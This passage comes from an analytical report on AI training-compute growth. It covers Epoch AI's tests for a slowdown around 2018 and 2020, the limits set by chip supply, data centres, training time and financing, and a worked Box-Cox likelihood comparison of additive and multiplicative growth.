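| Kinked exponential | 201.5 | 0.51 | 4.2x (3.6x–4.9x) | January 2018 (October 2016–August 2019) |
| Discontinuous exponential | 203.2 | 0.54 | 4.8x (3.8x–6.0x) | August 2018 (September 2014–June 2020) |
| Hyperbolic | 261.6 | 0.76 | – | – |

Both curves with a break beat the simple exponential in all 1,000 resamples. The search for a break date cannot explain this. The standard test gives the kinked curve a p-value of about 1.5e-7. Multiplying that by 173, the number of months from January 2010 to May 2024, is a conservative correction for having tried every month, and the result is still only about 0.00003. The same correction would eliminate the evidence for a break among notable models, where the p-value was about 0.01.

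The break also appears when the group is larger or smaller than ten models. Epoch AI repeated the comparison for every group from the top 5 to the top 20, this time allowing a jump, and the simple exponential did worse in every resample for every group size.

Something changed around 2018, but it is less clear that the growth rate fell by much. The BIC scores of the kinked and discontinuous curves differ by less than 2 points, too little to choose between them. In the kinked curve, growth slowed to 4.2x a year. In the discontinuous curve, growth since the jump has been 4.8x a year, with an interval that includes the simple exponential's 5.3x, so most of the change could be a one-time shift in level.

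The dates are vague for a related reason. Hidalgo, Lee and Seo showed in *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2019) that when the line bends without jumping, but the analyst also allows for a jump, the error in the estimated date shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes eight times as many AI models. Epoch's interval for the date of the break is indeed about twice as wide when Epoch allows for a jump.

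Cross-validation supports the break much less strongly than the BIC does. Adding a kink lowers the average squared error on models left out of the fit only from 0.53 to 0.51, and adding a jump raises it slightly. The break improves the fit to past models but does little to improve predictions for models outside the fit. The choice of curve still matters for longer projections, because over five years, growth of 4.2x a year multiplies compute by about 1,300 and growth of 5.3x a year multiplies it by about 4,200.

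Epoch AI chose the kinked curve and summarised recent frontier growth as about 4x a year. It said it was not confident in this interpretation, because the result depends on whether the curve is allowed to jump and on which outliers the data include. For example, the discontinuous curve has the lowest BIC when the two AlphaGo systems are restored to the data.

### Why growth might have slowed in 2018

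Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to developers running out of unused capacity. In the early 2010s, experiments used a tiny fraction of the computing power that already existed. Once researchers saw that larger networks gave better results, they could scale up quickly by adding GPUs to small clusters. Epoch suggests that this became harder beyond about 1e22 FLOP, because larger runs needed dedicated clusters and better hardware, and compute could then grow only as fast as companies built that capacity. Epoch is not confident in this account and says it did not have enough information to determine the cause.

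The record-holders fit part of Epoch AI's explanation. In Epoch's later table, which gives low figures for the AlphaGo systems, Google's translation system GNMT reached 6.6e21 FLOP in September 2016. Three years later the record was only about three times as high, at 2.2e22 FLOP, held by Nvidia's Megatron-BERT. For most of that time the record was just below 1e22 FLOP, roughly where Epoch's explanation would put the obstacle.

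But then the record rose another 14-fold in eight months, mainly through DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar and then GPT-3. This looks more like a pause followed by a rebound than a lasting slowdown, and a curve with only one break cannot represent a pause. However, this interpretation rests on a handful of models, and Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to record-holders because outliers dominate them.

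Sevilla and colleagues suggested other explanations for the slower growth they saw among large-scale systems: the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, limited budgets, and models that companies never disclosed. The chip shortage came too late to explain a break in 2018. The difficulty of splitting a model fits better, and it is close to Epoch's account, since both concern running very large clusters.

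Lohn put more weight on money. From OpenAI's results on programming problems, he calculated that raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the success rate from about 64% to 74%, while even $1 trillion would raise it only to about 91%. He also noted that the gaps between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then to 1,000. Lohn thought it unlikely that anyone could continue the trend of the 2010s, and nobody has. But growth did not slow further after he wrote. Grok 3, released 23 months after GPT-4, used about 17 times as much compute according to Epoch AI's table, or about 4.3x growth a year. Diminishing returns may have helped end the fastest period of growth, but companies kept multiplying the compute used in their largest runs.

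### Language models and the break in 2020

Language models show another apparent slowdown, two years later. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, with an interval of 7.4x to 12.2x. That is about twice the rate for notable models of all kinds. The period starts when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Epoch then compared the four curves for all of these language models and for the ten largest at any given time.

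| Curve | BIC, all notable language models | BIC, ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 682.7 | 151.2 |
| Kinked exponential | 693.2 | 136.3 |
| Discontinuous exponential | 694.8 | 135.7 |
| Hyperbolic | 693.3 | 169.9 |

For all language models together, the simple exponential has the lowest score by more than 10 points. For the ten largest, both curves with a break do better than the simple exponential in 98% of resamples. The kinked curve breaks in June 2020 (interval April 2019 to December 2021), and compute then grows 5.0x a year (3.1x to 7.3x). Cross-validation supports this break more clearly than the one in 2018, with the error falling from 0.51 to 0.42.

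Epoch AI's interpretation is that language models began with little compute, grew quickly once they became popular, and slowed when they caught up with the frontier of the whole field at about the time of GPT-3. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-1 took 1.8e19 FLOP to train in June 2018 and GPT-3 took 3.1e23 two years later, about 17,000 times as much. Growth that fast can last only while a developer is using far less compute than it could afford. Once the largest language models were also the largest models of any kind, their compute could grow no faster than the frontier.

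This account of why the rate changed is persuasive, but it depends partly on the starting date. GNMT, which held the 2016 compute record among AI systems of any kind, was also a language model, and it came nine months before Epoch's series begins. Epoch started the series in June 2017 because it had compute figures for only 21 earlier notable language models. If it ranked only the models inside that window, the first ten would have qualified as the ten largest however small they were, and the early growth would look steeper than it was. The account is better supported for Transformer-based models, which did start small, than for language models in general.

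Epoch's doubts are about the recent rate. It recommended a figure of about 5x a year for the largest language models but accepted that the data were also consistent with 7x. The discontinuous curve gives 6.7x a year since the break, and its BIC is almost the same as the kinked curve's.

### Whether growth has accelerated

The frontier data are strong evidence against a growth rate that rises smoothly, as it does on a hyperbolic curve. Without the AlphaGo systems, the hyperbolic curve's BIC is 39 points worse than the simple exponential's, and it does worse in every resample. It also fits the ten largest language models poorly. These results are what one would expect if growth slowed, since the growth rate on a hyperbolic curve can only rise.

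Epoch AI could not rule out acceleration among notable models of all sizes, where the hyperbolic curve fit almost as well as the simple exponential. Compute growth can speed up across notable models as a group while it slows among the largest ones. For example, more of the notable models might be language models, whose compute was growing 9.5x a year from a low base. The acceleration would then come from a change in the kinds of model researchers build, and it would end once the group caught up with the frontier.

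The change in growth rate around 2010 looks more like a step from one roughly constant rate to a higher one than part of a continuous acceleration. The long record is the best evidence for acceleration: compute grew about 1.5x a year before 2010 and about 4x a year afterwards, which Epoch AI remarked might reflect smoothly accelerating growth. But if the growth rate depended on the level of compute, as the hyperbolic equation requires, it should have kept rising after 2010 as compute grew by another ten or so orders of magnitude, and at the frontier it fell.

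### Evidence since May 2024

Nobody appears to have rerun these comparisons on data from 2025 or 2026 and published the results. When Epoch AI refitted the trend for notable models up to September 2025, it used a single straight line and cited its 2024 analysis as justification. Its dashboard also gives one constant rate for language models since 2020, without testing for a break. Even a rerun would be slow to detect a recent change, because Epoch's rule requires at least ten models after any break.

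Comparing one year with the next is an unreliable way to measure the growth rate. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of strategic competition over AI, calculates that the median training compute of notable models rose 48-fold from 2023 to 2024 but only 1.35-fold in 2025. It attributes the first figure to the arrival of large language models and uses the second as its estimate of current growth. Averaged over the two years, the median rose about 8-fold a year, which is far from either figure.

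Epoch AI's table has no model from 2024 that used more compute than Gemini Ultra in December 2023, so the record for training compute did not change in the year when the median rose 48-fold. A yearly median depends heavily on which models count as notable and which of them have compute estimates, and both can change a lot in a year.

The slower rate that Epoch found can be roughly checked against the record-holding models. The record for training compute rose by about 4.2x a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the same as the kinked curve's rate after 2018. If Grok 4 still held the record in September 2026, the average since GPT-3 would drop to about 3.2x a year, though undisclosed runs could account for the drop.

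The supply of AI chips still multiplies each year, but by a much smaller factor than before. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 chip arrived and demand surged after ChatGPT, but has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than chip supply for a while if developers give a larger share of their chips to a single run or run it for longer, but neither can increase indefinitely.

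## The case that growth will slow towards constant yearly additions

The serious case for additive growth concerns future training compute, which depends on chip factories, electricity and money. If the supply of these could grow by only about the same amount each year, training compute would eventually grow by a roughly constant amount each year too. No author appears to have argued that training compute has grown additively over the whole period since 2010.

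### Stocks and additions

A training run uses part of the world's stock of chips, and chip factories add to that stock. Suppose the stock starts at S₀ and factories add the same computing power, A, every year. After n years the stock is

S = S₀ + nA

which is a straight line. Now suppose that A was last year's addition and that each year's addition is r times the one before. Then

S = S₀ + A(r + r² + … + rⁿ)

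If r is greater than 1, recent additions eventually make up most of the stock, so it also grows about r-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and that this stock had tripled during the year. About 13.3 million H100-equivalents were therefore sold in 2025. The table shows three ways the stock could grow from there, in millions of H100-equivalents.

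| End of year | Additions stay the same | Additions grow 1.49x a year | Additions grow 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2026 | 33 | 40 | 53 |
| 2027 | 47 | 69 | 137 |
| 2028 | 60 | 114 | 345 |
| 2029 | 73 | 179 | 866 |
| Growth during 2029 | 22% | 58% | 151% |

The last column assumes that chip sales keep growing at their recent pace. In the middle column, buyers spend the same amount every year, but a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing power as the year before, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Only the first column shows constant yearly additions. It assumes that the computing power of the chips sold each year stays flat, which is a much stronger assumption than flat spending.

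The table also doesn't account for chips wearing out. If they lasted five years, the stock in the first column would level off at five years' worth of constant additions, or about 67 million, because new chips would then only replace old ones.

### Longer waits for each new expansion

In 2025, Epoch AI argued in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer. A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days, but larger projects require the developer or its suppliers to build things first.

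| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

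The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase. Because investors don't know what the next expansion will earn, Epoch expects them to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to wait for the products of one step before they pay for the next. As lead times grow, the steps come further apart.

Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2x a year. At that pace, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times.

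The size of this delay is uncertain. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude, so an extra year for each tenfold increase would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch gets five years by letting the delays accumulate as compute grows. The essay is also inconsistent about the extra time per tenfold increase. It estimates about a year, but suggests in its closing caveat that the extra time might be "4 months instead of 8 months".

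Lengthening lead times would not make growth additive. At 2.2x a year, compute takes 2.9 years to rise tenfold. If the next three tenfold increases took 3.9, 4.9 and 5.9 years, the yearly growth factor would fall to 1.8x, then 1.6x, then 1.5x. But each step would add ten times as much compute as the last and take only a year longer, so the amount added per year would still rise steeply. In this simplified illustration, which is not Epoch's model, growth is slower than exponential but much faster than linear.

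So far the waits have been about as long as Epoch AI expected, but investors have not held back. It finds that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. Growth has sped up since the period used in the original argument, which based its 2.2x growth rate on a rise in spending from about $6 billion to $13 billion between mid-2024 and mid-2025.

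Lead times can also shrink. xAI completed its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money to build. But no one has shown that a new chip factory can be built nearly that fast, and the largest expansions would need new factories.

### The limit on training time

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts a very long run commits itself to methods and chips that will be out of date by the end. Beyond some length, it would do better to start later with better technology and finish on the same day.

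A little calculus gives the best length. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and lasts T years, so it starts T years before that date. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of the run is proportional to

T × exp(−gT)

The first factor rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because a longer run has to start earlier, with worse technology. Their product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. So g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

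This matches Epoch's median of 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The interval is wide mainly because the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Epoch estimates it at 2x to 6x a year, and faster progress makes long training runs less worthwhile.

Epoch fitted a trend to 38 frontier language models and found that training runs were getting 1.4x longer each year. If that continues, runs will reach the limit in May 2027. The interval for that date spans August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may already have reached the limit.

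If compute grows 5x a year and longer training runs supply 1.4x of that, growth would fall to about 3.6x a year once runs reached the limit on training time, unless developers added chips faster to compensate. Epoch AI suggests that they might, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters. The limit on training time does not by itself lead to additive growth, because the other factors can keep multiplying.

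### When budgets stop rising

Vladimir Nesov argues that once budgets stop rising, growth in compute will fall from about 3.55x a year to about 1.4x, the rate at which chips' computing power per dollar improves. A rise of about 2,000-fold, which takes six years at the faster rate, would then take nearly 23 years.

But 1.4x a year is still multiplicative growth, only slower. The middle column of the table of chip stocks shows a similar case. For growth to become additive, the computing power that a dollar buys would also have to rise by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. Some economists think that productivity in general grows this way. Computing power per dollar could do so if chipmakers' research budgets levelled off along with their sales, but that is a separate assumption.

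Spending can't keep rising at its present rate for long. Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The large cloud companies had been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. At that pace, total AI spending would rise tenfold in a little over four years, to nearly a tenth of today's world output. More recently, Understanding AI reported a 118% rise for the five largest spenders.

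Those companies are already running short of their own cash. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to keep increasing that spending.

Borrowing has been easier than that might suggest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes an expansion for which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did not need to raise the money itself. Anthropic announced the expansion in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for it.

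Anthropic's suppliers took on much of the risk. Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without that protection. They charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the main protected portion, partly because they are repaid last.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That conclusion is reasonable for projects costing tens of billions of dollars, but it is less well supported for a trillion-dollar project, because Broadcom and Google can't guarantee unlimited debt and lenders haven't yet seen how these loans perform in a downturn.

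Revenue figures support both sides of the argument. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* says that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, and that Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. If revenue keeps tripling, budgets can keep rising. But the two companies' combined revenue was only about a tenth of yearly capital spending on AI, although that spending also serves many other customers.

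If money runs short, compute might not grow steadily at all. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an analysis of whether current spending is sustainable, leaves open whether AI would settle into a slower exponential or enter an "AI winter", and whether some of the leading companies would fail. In a winter, yearly additions would shrink, so compute would grow by neither a constant factor nor a constant amount.

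### Power and construction

Data-centre construction comes closest to constant additions. Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026) cites figures from the property firm CBRE showing that capacity under construction in North America's primary markets fell from 6.4 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2024 to 6 GW at the end of 2025. If the amount under construction stays flat and each project takes equally long, builders complete the same amount every year. For example, if projects take two years, 6 GW under construction means about 3 GW completed a year.

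These figures cover all data centres, not only those for AI, and leave out newer locations. Some of the largest AI sites are in places that were never major data-centre hubs, such as Memphis, Tennessee, and Abilene, Texas.

The US pipeline of planned data center capacity, however, grew from 93 GW to 241 GW during 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025*. Companies added 25 GW in the last quarter, half as much as in the quarter before. But only a third of the pipeline was under active development, and many of the other projects may never go ahead, so the pipeline is better evidence of what companies want to build than of what they will complete.

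If the same amount of power were added every year, the amount of compute added would still grow each year, as long as chips kept becoming more efficient at their recent rate. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into computing power and found about 100,000 H100-equivalents from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, and about 1.7 million from 1.9 GW two years later. Computing power per gigawatt therefore rose by about 80%.

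### What the supply figures show

Chip sales are still growing, although their growth has slowed from sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5x a year. If additions were becoming constant, sales should be levelling off. Nvidia's sales show how growth can slow in percentage terms without becoming additive. According to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, its third-quarter sales were about 74,000 H100-equivalents in 2022, 343,000 in 2023 and 832,000 in 2024. The yearly growth factor fell from 4.6x to 2.4x, but quarterly sales rose by 269,000 in the first year and by 490,000 in the second.

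The current rate may only look slow compared with the surge of 2023. Another Epoch AI estimate is that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3x a year from 2019. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but these signs are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

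Later figures in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* don't suggest that sales are flattening either. Computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year, and the total computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

The largest data centres give more direct evidence of how much compute a single training run might use. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3x a year). That estimate is based on only ten record-setting observations, and simulating errors in the data gave rates from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months (about 2.5x a year).

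Epoch's table of sites also allows a simple comparison between growth by a constant factor and growth by a constant amount. Each period below runs from one record to another, and the last ends with a site that Meta hasn't finished building.

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Added per year | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to June 2025 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 250,000 | 3.9x |
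| June 2025 to May 2026 | 300,000 | 760,000 | 500,000 | 2.7x |
| May 2026 to January 2028 (planned) | 760,000 | 3,700,000 | 1,800,000 | 2.7x |

Capacities are in H100-equivalents. The yearly growth factor falls after the first period and then stays about the same, while the amount added per year rises more than sevenfold over the three periods. This looks much more like multiplicative growth at a reduced rate than additive growth. The exact numbers depend on the choice of endpoints, and the last row depends on Meta finishing on time.

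The record will not rise smoothly in the meantime. After SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 took the lead, Epoch AI did not expect a much larger data centre to open until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to the trend once several larger sites opened. An observer in early 2027 could easily mistake that pause for a lasting slowdown. The largest data centre is also not necessarily the largest training cluster, since a company can divide one site between several uses or connect several sites for one run.

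The leading developers' spending on compute is rising faster than the world's chip supply. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures cover all the compute the companies buy, including what they use to serve customers, so they don't measure how fast individual training runs are growing.

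### Taking a larger share of the chips

Training runs can outgrow the world's chip supply only while their share of it rises. The compute of the largest run is roughly

world's stock of chips × developer's share × run's share of the developer's chips × training time × utilisation

where the stock is measured by its speed. If the stock grows 2.6x a year, then training compute can grow 5x a year only if the other terms together grow 1.9x. Longer runs currently provide about 1.4x, which leaves another 1.4x or so to come from the two shares and from utilisation. Once runs stop getting longer, the shares would have to provide nearly all of the 1.9x. None of these shares can exceed 100%.

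The leading developers could still expand by using a larger share of existing AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably held 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the share is still below half when Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are included. The rest runs other companies' models, recommendation systems and other workloads. A developer can sometimes take over a competitor's capacity too. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

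Frontier developers could soon run out of room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers begin with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their capacity each year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. It would reach 100% after about five and a half years, but competition and long-term contracts would probably stop them well before then. The rental price of AI chips had already risen about 30% in 2026.

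Developers could also give a larger share of their own chips to a single run. Assuming 30% utilisation and a peak speed of 1e15 FLOP/s per H100, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could perform about 4e27 FLOP in three months, eight times as much as Grok 4's training run. An eightfold rise in the run's share would let training compute outgrow supply by 1.9x a year for about three years, but OpenAI would then have no chips left for experiments or customers.

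Developers may not want to devote a larger share of their compute to their largest training runs, as OpenAI's smaller training run for GPT-5 suggests. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens from AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Developers can't use a chip for training while it is serving customers, so the share of compute available for the largest runs could fall even while a developer's total compute rises.

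Once the shares stop rising, training compute can grow only as fast as the chip stock. Epoch AI calculates that for the leading developers to keep increasing training compute 4x a year after that, capital spending would have to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. If spending stayed flat but chips kept improving by 1.49x a year, training compute would eventually grow by about half each year. It would rise by a constant amount only if the computing power sold each year also stopped growing.

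## How to test which form fits, using power transforms and likelihoods

Nobody appears to have published a test that covers both additive and multiplicative growth in training compute. Epoch AI's 2024 comparison left out additive growth and the forms between additive and exponential growth. A power transform covers that range with a single parameter. Nobody seems to have fitted one to training compute, but the method is standard in statistics, and a few models are enough to show how it works.

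### One family of scales

The usual family of power transforms comes from Box and Cox's *An Analysis of Transformations* (1964). For compute C and a parameter λ (lambda), the transformed value is

z = (C^λ − 1) / λ if λ is not zero

z = ln C if λ is zero

With λ = 1, z is C − 1, the ordinary scale moved down by one. With λ = 0.5, it is a square-root scale. As λ approaches 0, z approaches ln C, because C^λ is almost exactly 1 + λ ln C when λ is tiny, and subtracting 1 and dividing by λ leaves ln C. The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the same limit with calculus.

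Each value of λ also corresponds to a law of growth. Suppose that transformed compute rises in a straight line:

(C^λ − 1) / λ = a + bt

Differentiating both sides with respect to time gives

C^(λ − 1) × dC/dt = b

and therefore

dC/dt = b × C^(1 − λ)

The amount added per year is thus proportional to C^(1−λ). Dividing it by C gives the percentage growth rate, b × C^(−λ), which falls as compute rises if λ is positive, stays constant if λ is zero and rises if λ is negative.

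| λ | Yearly addition is proportional to | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing (it is constant) | additive |
| 0.5 | C^0.5 | quadratic in time |
| 1/3 | C^0.67 | cubic in time |
| 0 | C | multiplicative |
| −0.1 | C^1.1 | hyperbolic |

The cubic case matches a world where the number of chips, their speed and the training time each grow by a fixed amount every year. Negative values of λ give the hyperbolic equation, with ε = −λ, and the curve reaches infinity when 1 + λ(a + bt) falls to zero.

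Even small differences between λ and 0, the exponential case, matter because compute covers such a wide range. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3. If λ were 0.1, the continuous growth rate would have fallen by a factor of 1,700^0.1, or about 2.1, in the five years between the two models. If λ were −0.1, it would have risen by the same factor.

### Why R-squared cannot choose the scale

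R-squared values from straight lines fitted on different scales aren't comparable, so the highest one doesn't show which λ fits best. R-squared is the share of the variation that a line accounts for, and the amount of variation differs between scales.

A made-up example shows how comparing R-squared across scales can mislead. Three readings of 1, 2 and 4 are followed a year later by two readings of 90 and 110. A straight line has an R-squared of 0.98 on the ordinary scale and 0.95 on the logarithmic scale, which seems to favour additive growth. But R-squared is high on the ordinary scale mainly because the jump from about 2 to about 100 is so large that the fourfold spread among the first three readings hardly counts. A proper likelihood comparison favours the logarithmic scale by about 2.1 log-likelihood units.

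OnlineStatBook's *Box-Cox Transformations* warns that the variance of the residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted line) has the same problem. It is measured in squared FLOP on the ordinary scale but has no units on the logarithmic scale. Recording compute in units of 1e25 FLOP instead of single FLOP would divide the variance on the ordinary scale by 1e50 and leave the variance on the logarithmic scale unchanged.

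### The likelihood and its correction

The solution is to ask, for every λ, how probable the original compute figures are. Box and Cox assume that on the right scale the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance. That gives a probability density for the transformed values. To convert it into a density for the original ones, the analyst multiplies by the rate at which z changes with C, which is C^(λ − 1). This correction is the Jacobian. Taking logarithms and adding up over n models gives

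L(λ) = −(n/2) × ln(RSS / n) + (λ − 1) × Σ ln C

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals around the best straight line on the scale λ, and Σ ln C adds up the logarithms of all the compute figures. Statisticians call this the profile log-likelihood, because for each λ it uses the line and error variance that fit best. The first term rewards a close fit. The second removes the advantage that a scale would get merely from squeezing the numbers together. A change of units now adds the same constant to L for every λ, so it can't affect the choice.

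If L is one unit higher for one form than for another, the data are about 2.7 times as probable under that form. If it is three units higher, they are about 20 times as probable. In large samples, a 95% interval for λ contains every value whose L is within 1.92 of the maximum.

Box and Cox intended analysts to consider ease of interpretation as well as fit when choosing λ. They thought an analyst might reasonably choose the logarithm, which is easier to interpret, even if the square root fit slightly better. For compute, λ = 0 and λ = 1 are easier to interpret than other values because each corresponds to a simple account of how developers expand.

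### A five-model example

The following calculation is this report's own and uses Epoch AI's compute estimates. The five models are hand-picked systems with record or near-record compute, so the result illustrates the method but doesn't replace a fit to the full database. Time is measured in years from GPT-3's release.

| Model | Years | Compute | Best line, ordinary scale | Best line, log scale |
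|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | 3e23 | −1.1e26 | 3.0e23 |
| GPT-4 | 2.79 | 2e25 | 1.6e26 | 1.9e25 |
| Gemini Ultra | 3.52 | 5e25 | 2.4e26 | 5.7e25 |
| Grok 3 | 4.72 | 4.6e26 | 3.5e26 | 3.4e26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.11 | 5e26 | 3.9e26 | 6.1e26 |

The line fitted on the ordinary scale predicts an impossible negative amount of compute for GPT-3 and overestimates GPT-4's by a factor of eight. The line fitted on the log scale rises 4.4-fold a year and is within about 35% of every model's compute. The next table shows how the fit changes with λ. Log-likelihoods are relative to the log scale, so a negative number means a worse fit than the log scale gives.

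| λ | R-squared, five models | Log-likelihood, five models | Log-likelihood without GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 0.64 | −15.3 | −3.4 |
| 0.5 (quadratic) | 0.79 | −10.4 | −1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.981 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| 0 (multiplicative) | 0.996 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.986 | −3.7 | +0.1 |

With all five models, the log-likelihood is about 15 units higher on the log scale (λ = 0) than on the ordinary scale, a likelihood ratio of roughly four million to one. It is also about 3.5 units higher than at the neighbouring values, λ = 0.1 and λ = −0.1, which R-squared ranks in the opposite order. The maximum is at λ = −0.006, and the large-sample interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.06. At the ends of that interval, the growth rate would still change noticeably between GPT-3 and Grok 4, either falling by about a third or rising by more than half.

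That interval is surprisingly narrow for five points. In *The Box-Cox Transformation* (2021), Atkinson, Riani and Corbellini fitted the transform to illness ratings for 53 psychiatric patients and got an interval from −0.31 to 0.40. The compute figures are more informative about λ because they span a factor of 1,700, and the candidate curves differ widely over that range.

Most of that range comes from GPT-3. Without it, the other four models span a factor of only 25, and the lead over the ordinary scale drops to 3.4 units. The square-root scale is then less than 1.9 units behind the best value, so the usual rule can't exclude quadratic growth. Atkinson and colleagues warn that a few unusual observations can strongly affect the estimate of λ. GPT-3's compute follows from a known number of parameters and tokens, so it isn't an error to be thrown out, but a conclusion that depends so heavily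 on one model needs support from more data.

The large-sample formula also overstates the evidence, because it ignores that fitting a line uses up two of the five observations. Box and Cox give a Bayesian version that counts only the remaining three, which multiplies every lead by 3/5. The log scale's lead over the ordinary scale shrinks from about 15 units to 9. Without GPT-3, the multiplier is 2/4 and the lead is only 1.7 units, or odds of between five and six to one. By this measure, the five models are strong evidence against additive growth over the whole period, but the four later ones alone are weak evidence.

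### The shape of the trend and the spread of the errors

A power transform has to make the trend straight and the errors equally large along its whole length, but one value of λ may not do both.

Atkinson and colleagues show this with measurements of jaw length in 167 foetuses. Length rises in a straight line with age, which fits λ = 1, but the measurements also become more scattered with age, which favors a logarithm (λ = 0). The estimate was 0.75, a compromise that describes neither feature well. Anyone who read it as a growth law would wrongly conclude that jaw growth follows a slight curve.

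They fix this with a method from the statisticians Carroll and Ruppert, which applies the same transform to the data and to the trend. The trend then keeps its shape, and λ describes only the errors. For the jaw measurements, this method gave a straight line with λ = −0.08, close to the logarithm at λ = 0, so the trend was additive and the errors were proportional to length.

Training compute could follow the same pattern. Whatever the shape of the trend, estimates of compute tend to be wrong by a factor, not by a fixed number of FLOP. The linear fit in the five-model example assumes that the typical error is the same number of FLOP for every model. The fitted error is about 1.3e26 FLOP, more than 400 times GPT-3's training compute. An error that large is implausible for GPT-3, so the 15-unit lead partly reflects an unreasonable assumption about errors.

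A fairer version of additive growth keeps the straight line but measures the errors on the log scale:

ln C = ln(a + bt) + error

By this report's own calculation, the best line of this kind for the five models starts at GPT-3 and adds about 3.1e25 FLOP a year. It overestimates GPT-4's compute by a factor of more than four and underestimates that of both Grok models by a factor of about three. Multiplicative growth now leads by 9 units instead of 15 (both large-sample figures), so the choice of error model accounted for about 6 of the original 15 units and the shape of the trend for the other 9.

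Without GPT-3, constant-factor growth still leads in the fairer test, by 4.1 units, slightly more than before. The best-fitting straight line starts from zero compute about seven weeks before GPT-4's release. A developer cannot have gone from nothing to GPT-4 in that time, so this line would be implausible even if it fitted well.

### Related models and changing periods

The likelihood also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for record-holding models. Grok 3 and Grok 4 came from the same company five months apart, so together they provide less evidence than two independent models would. Using only running records adds another problem, because each entry must exceed the one before it.

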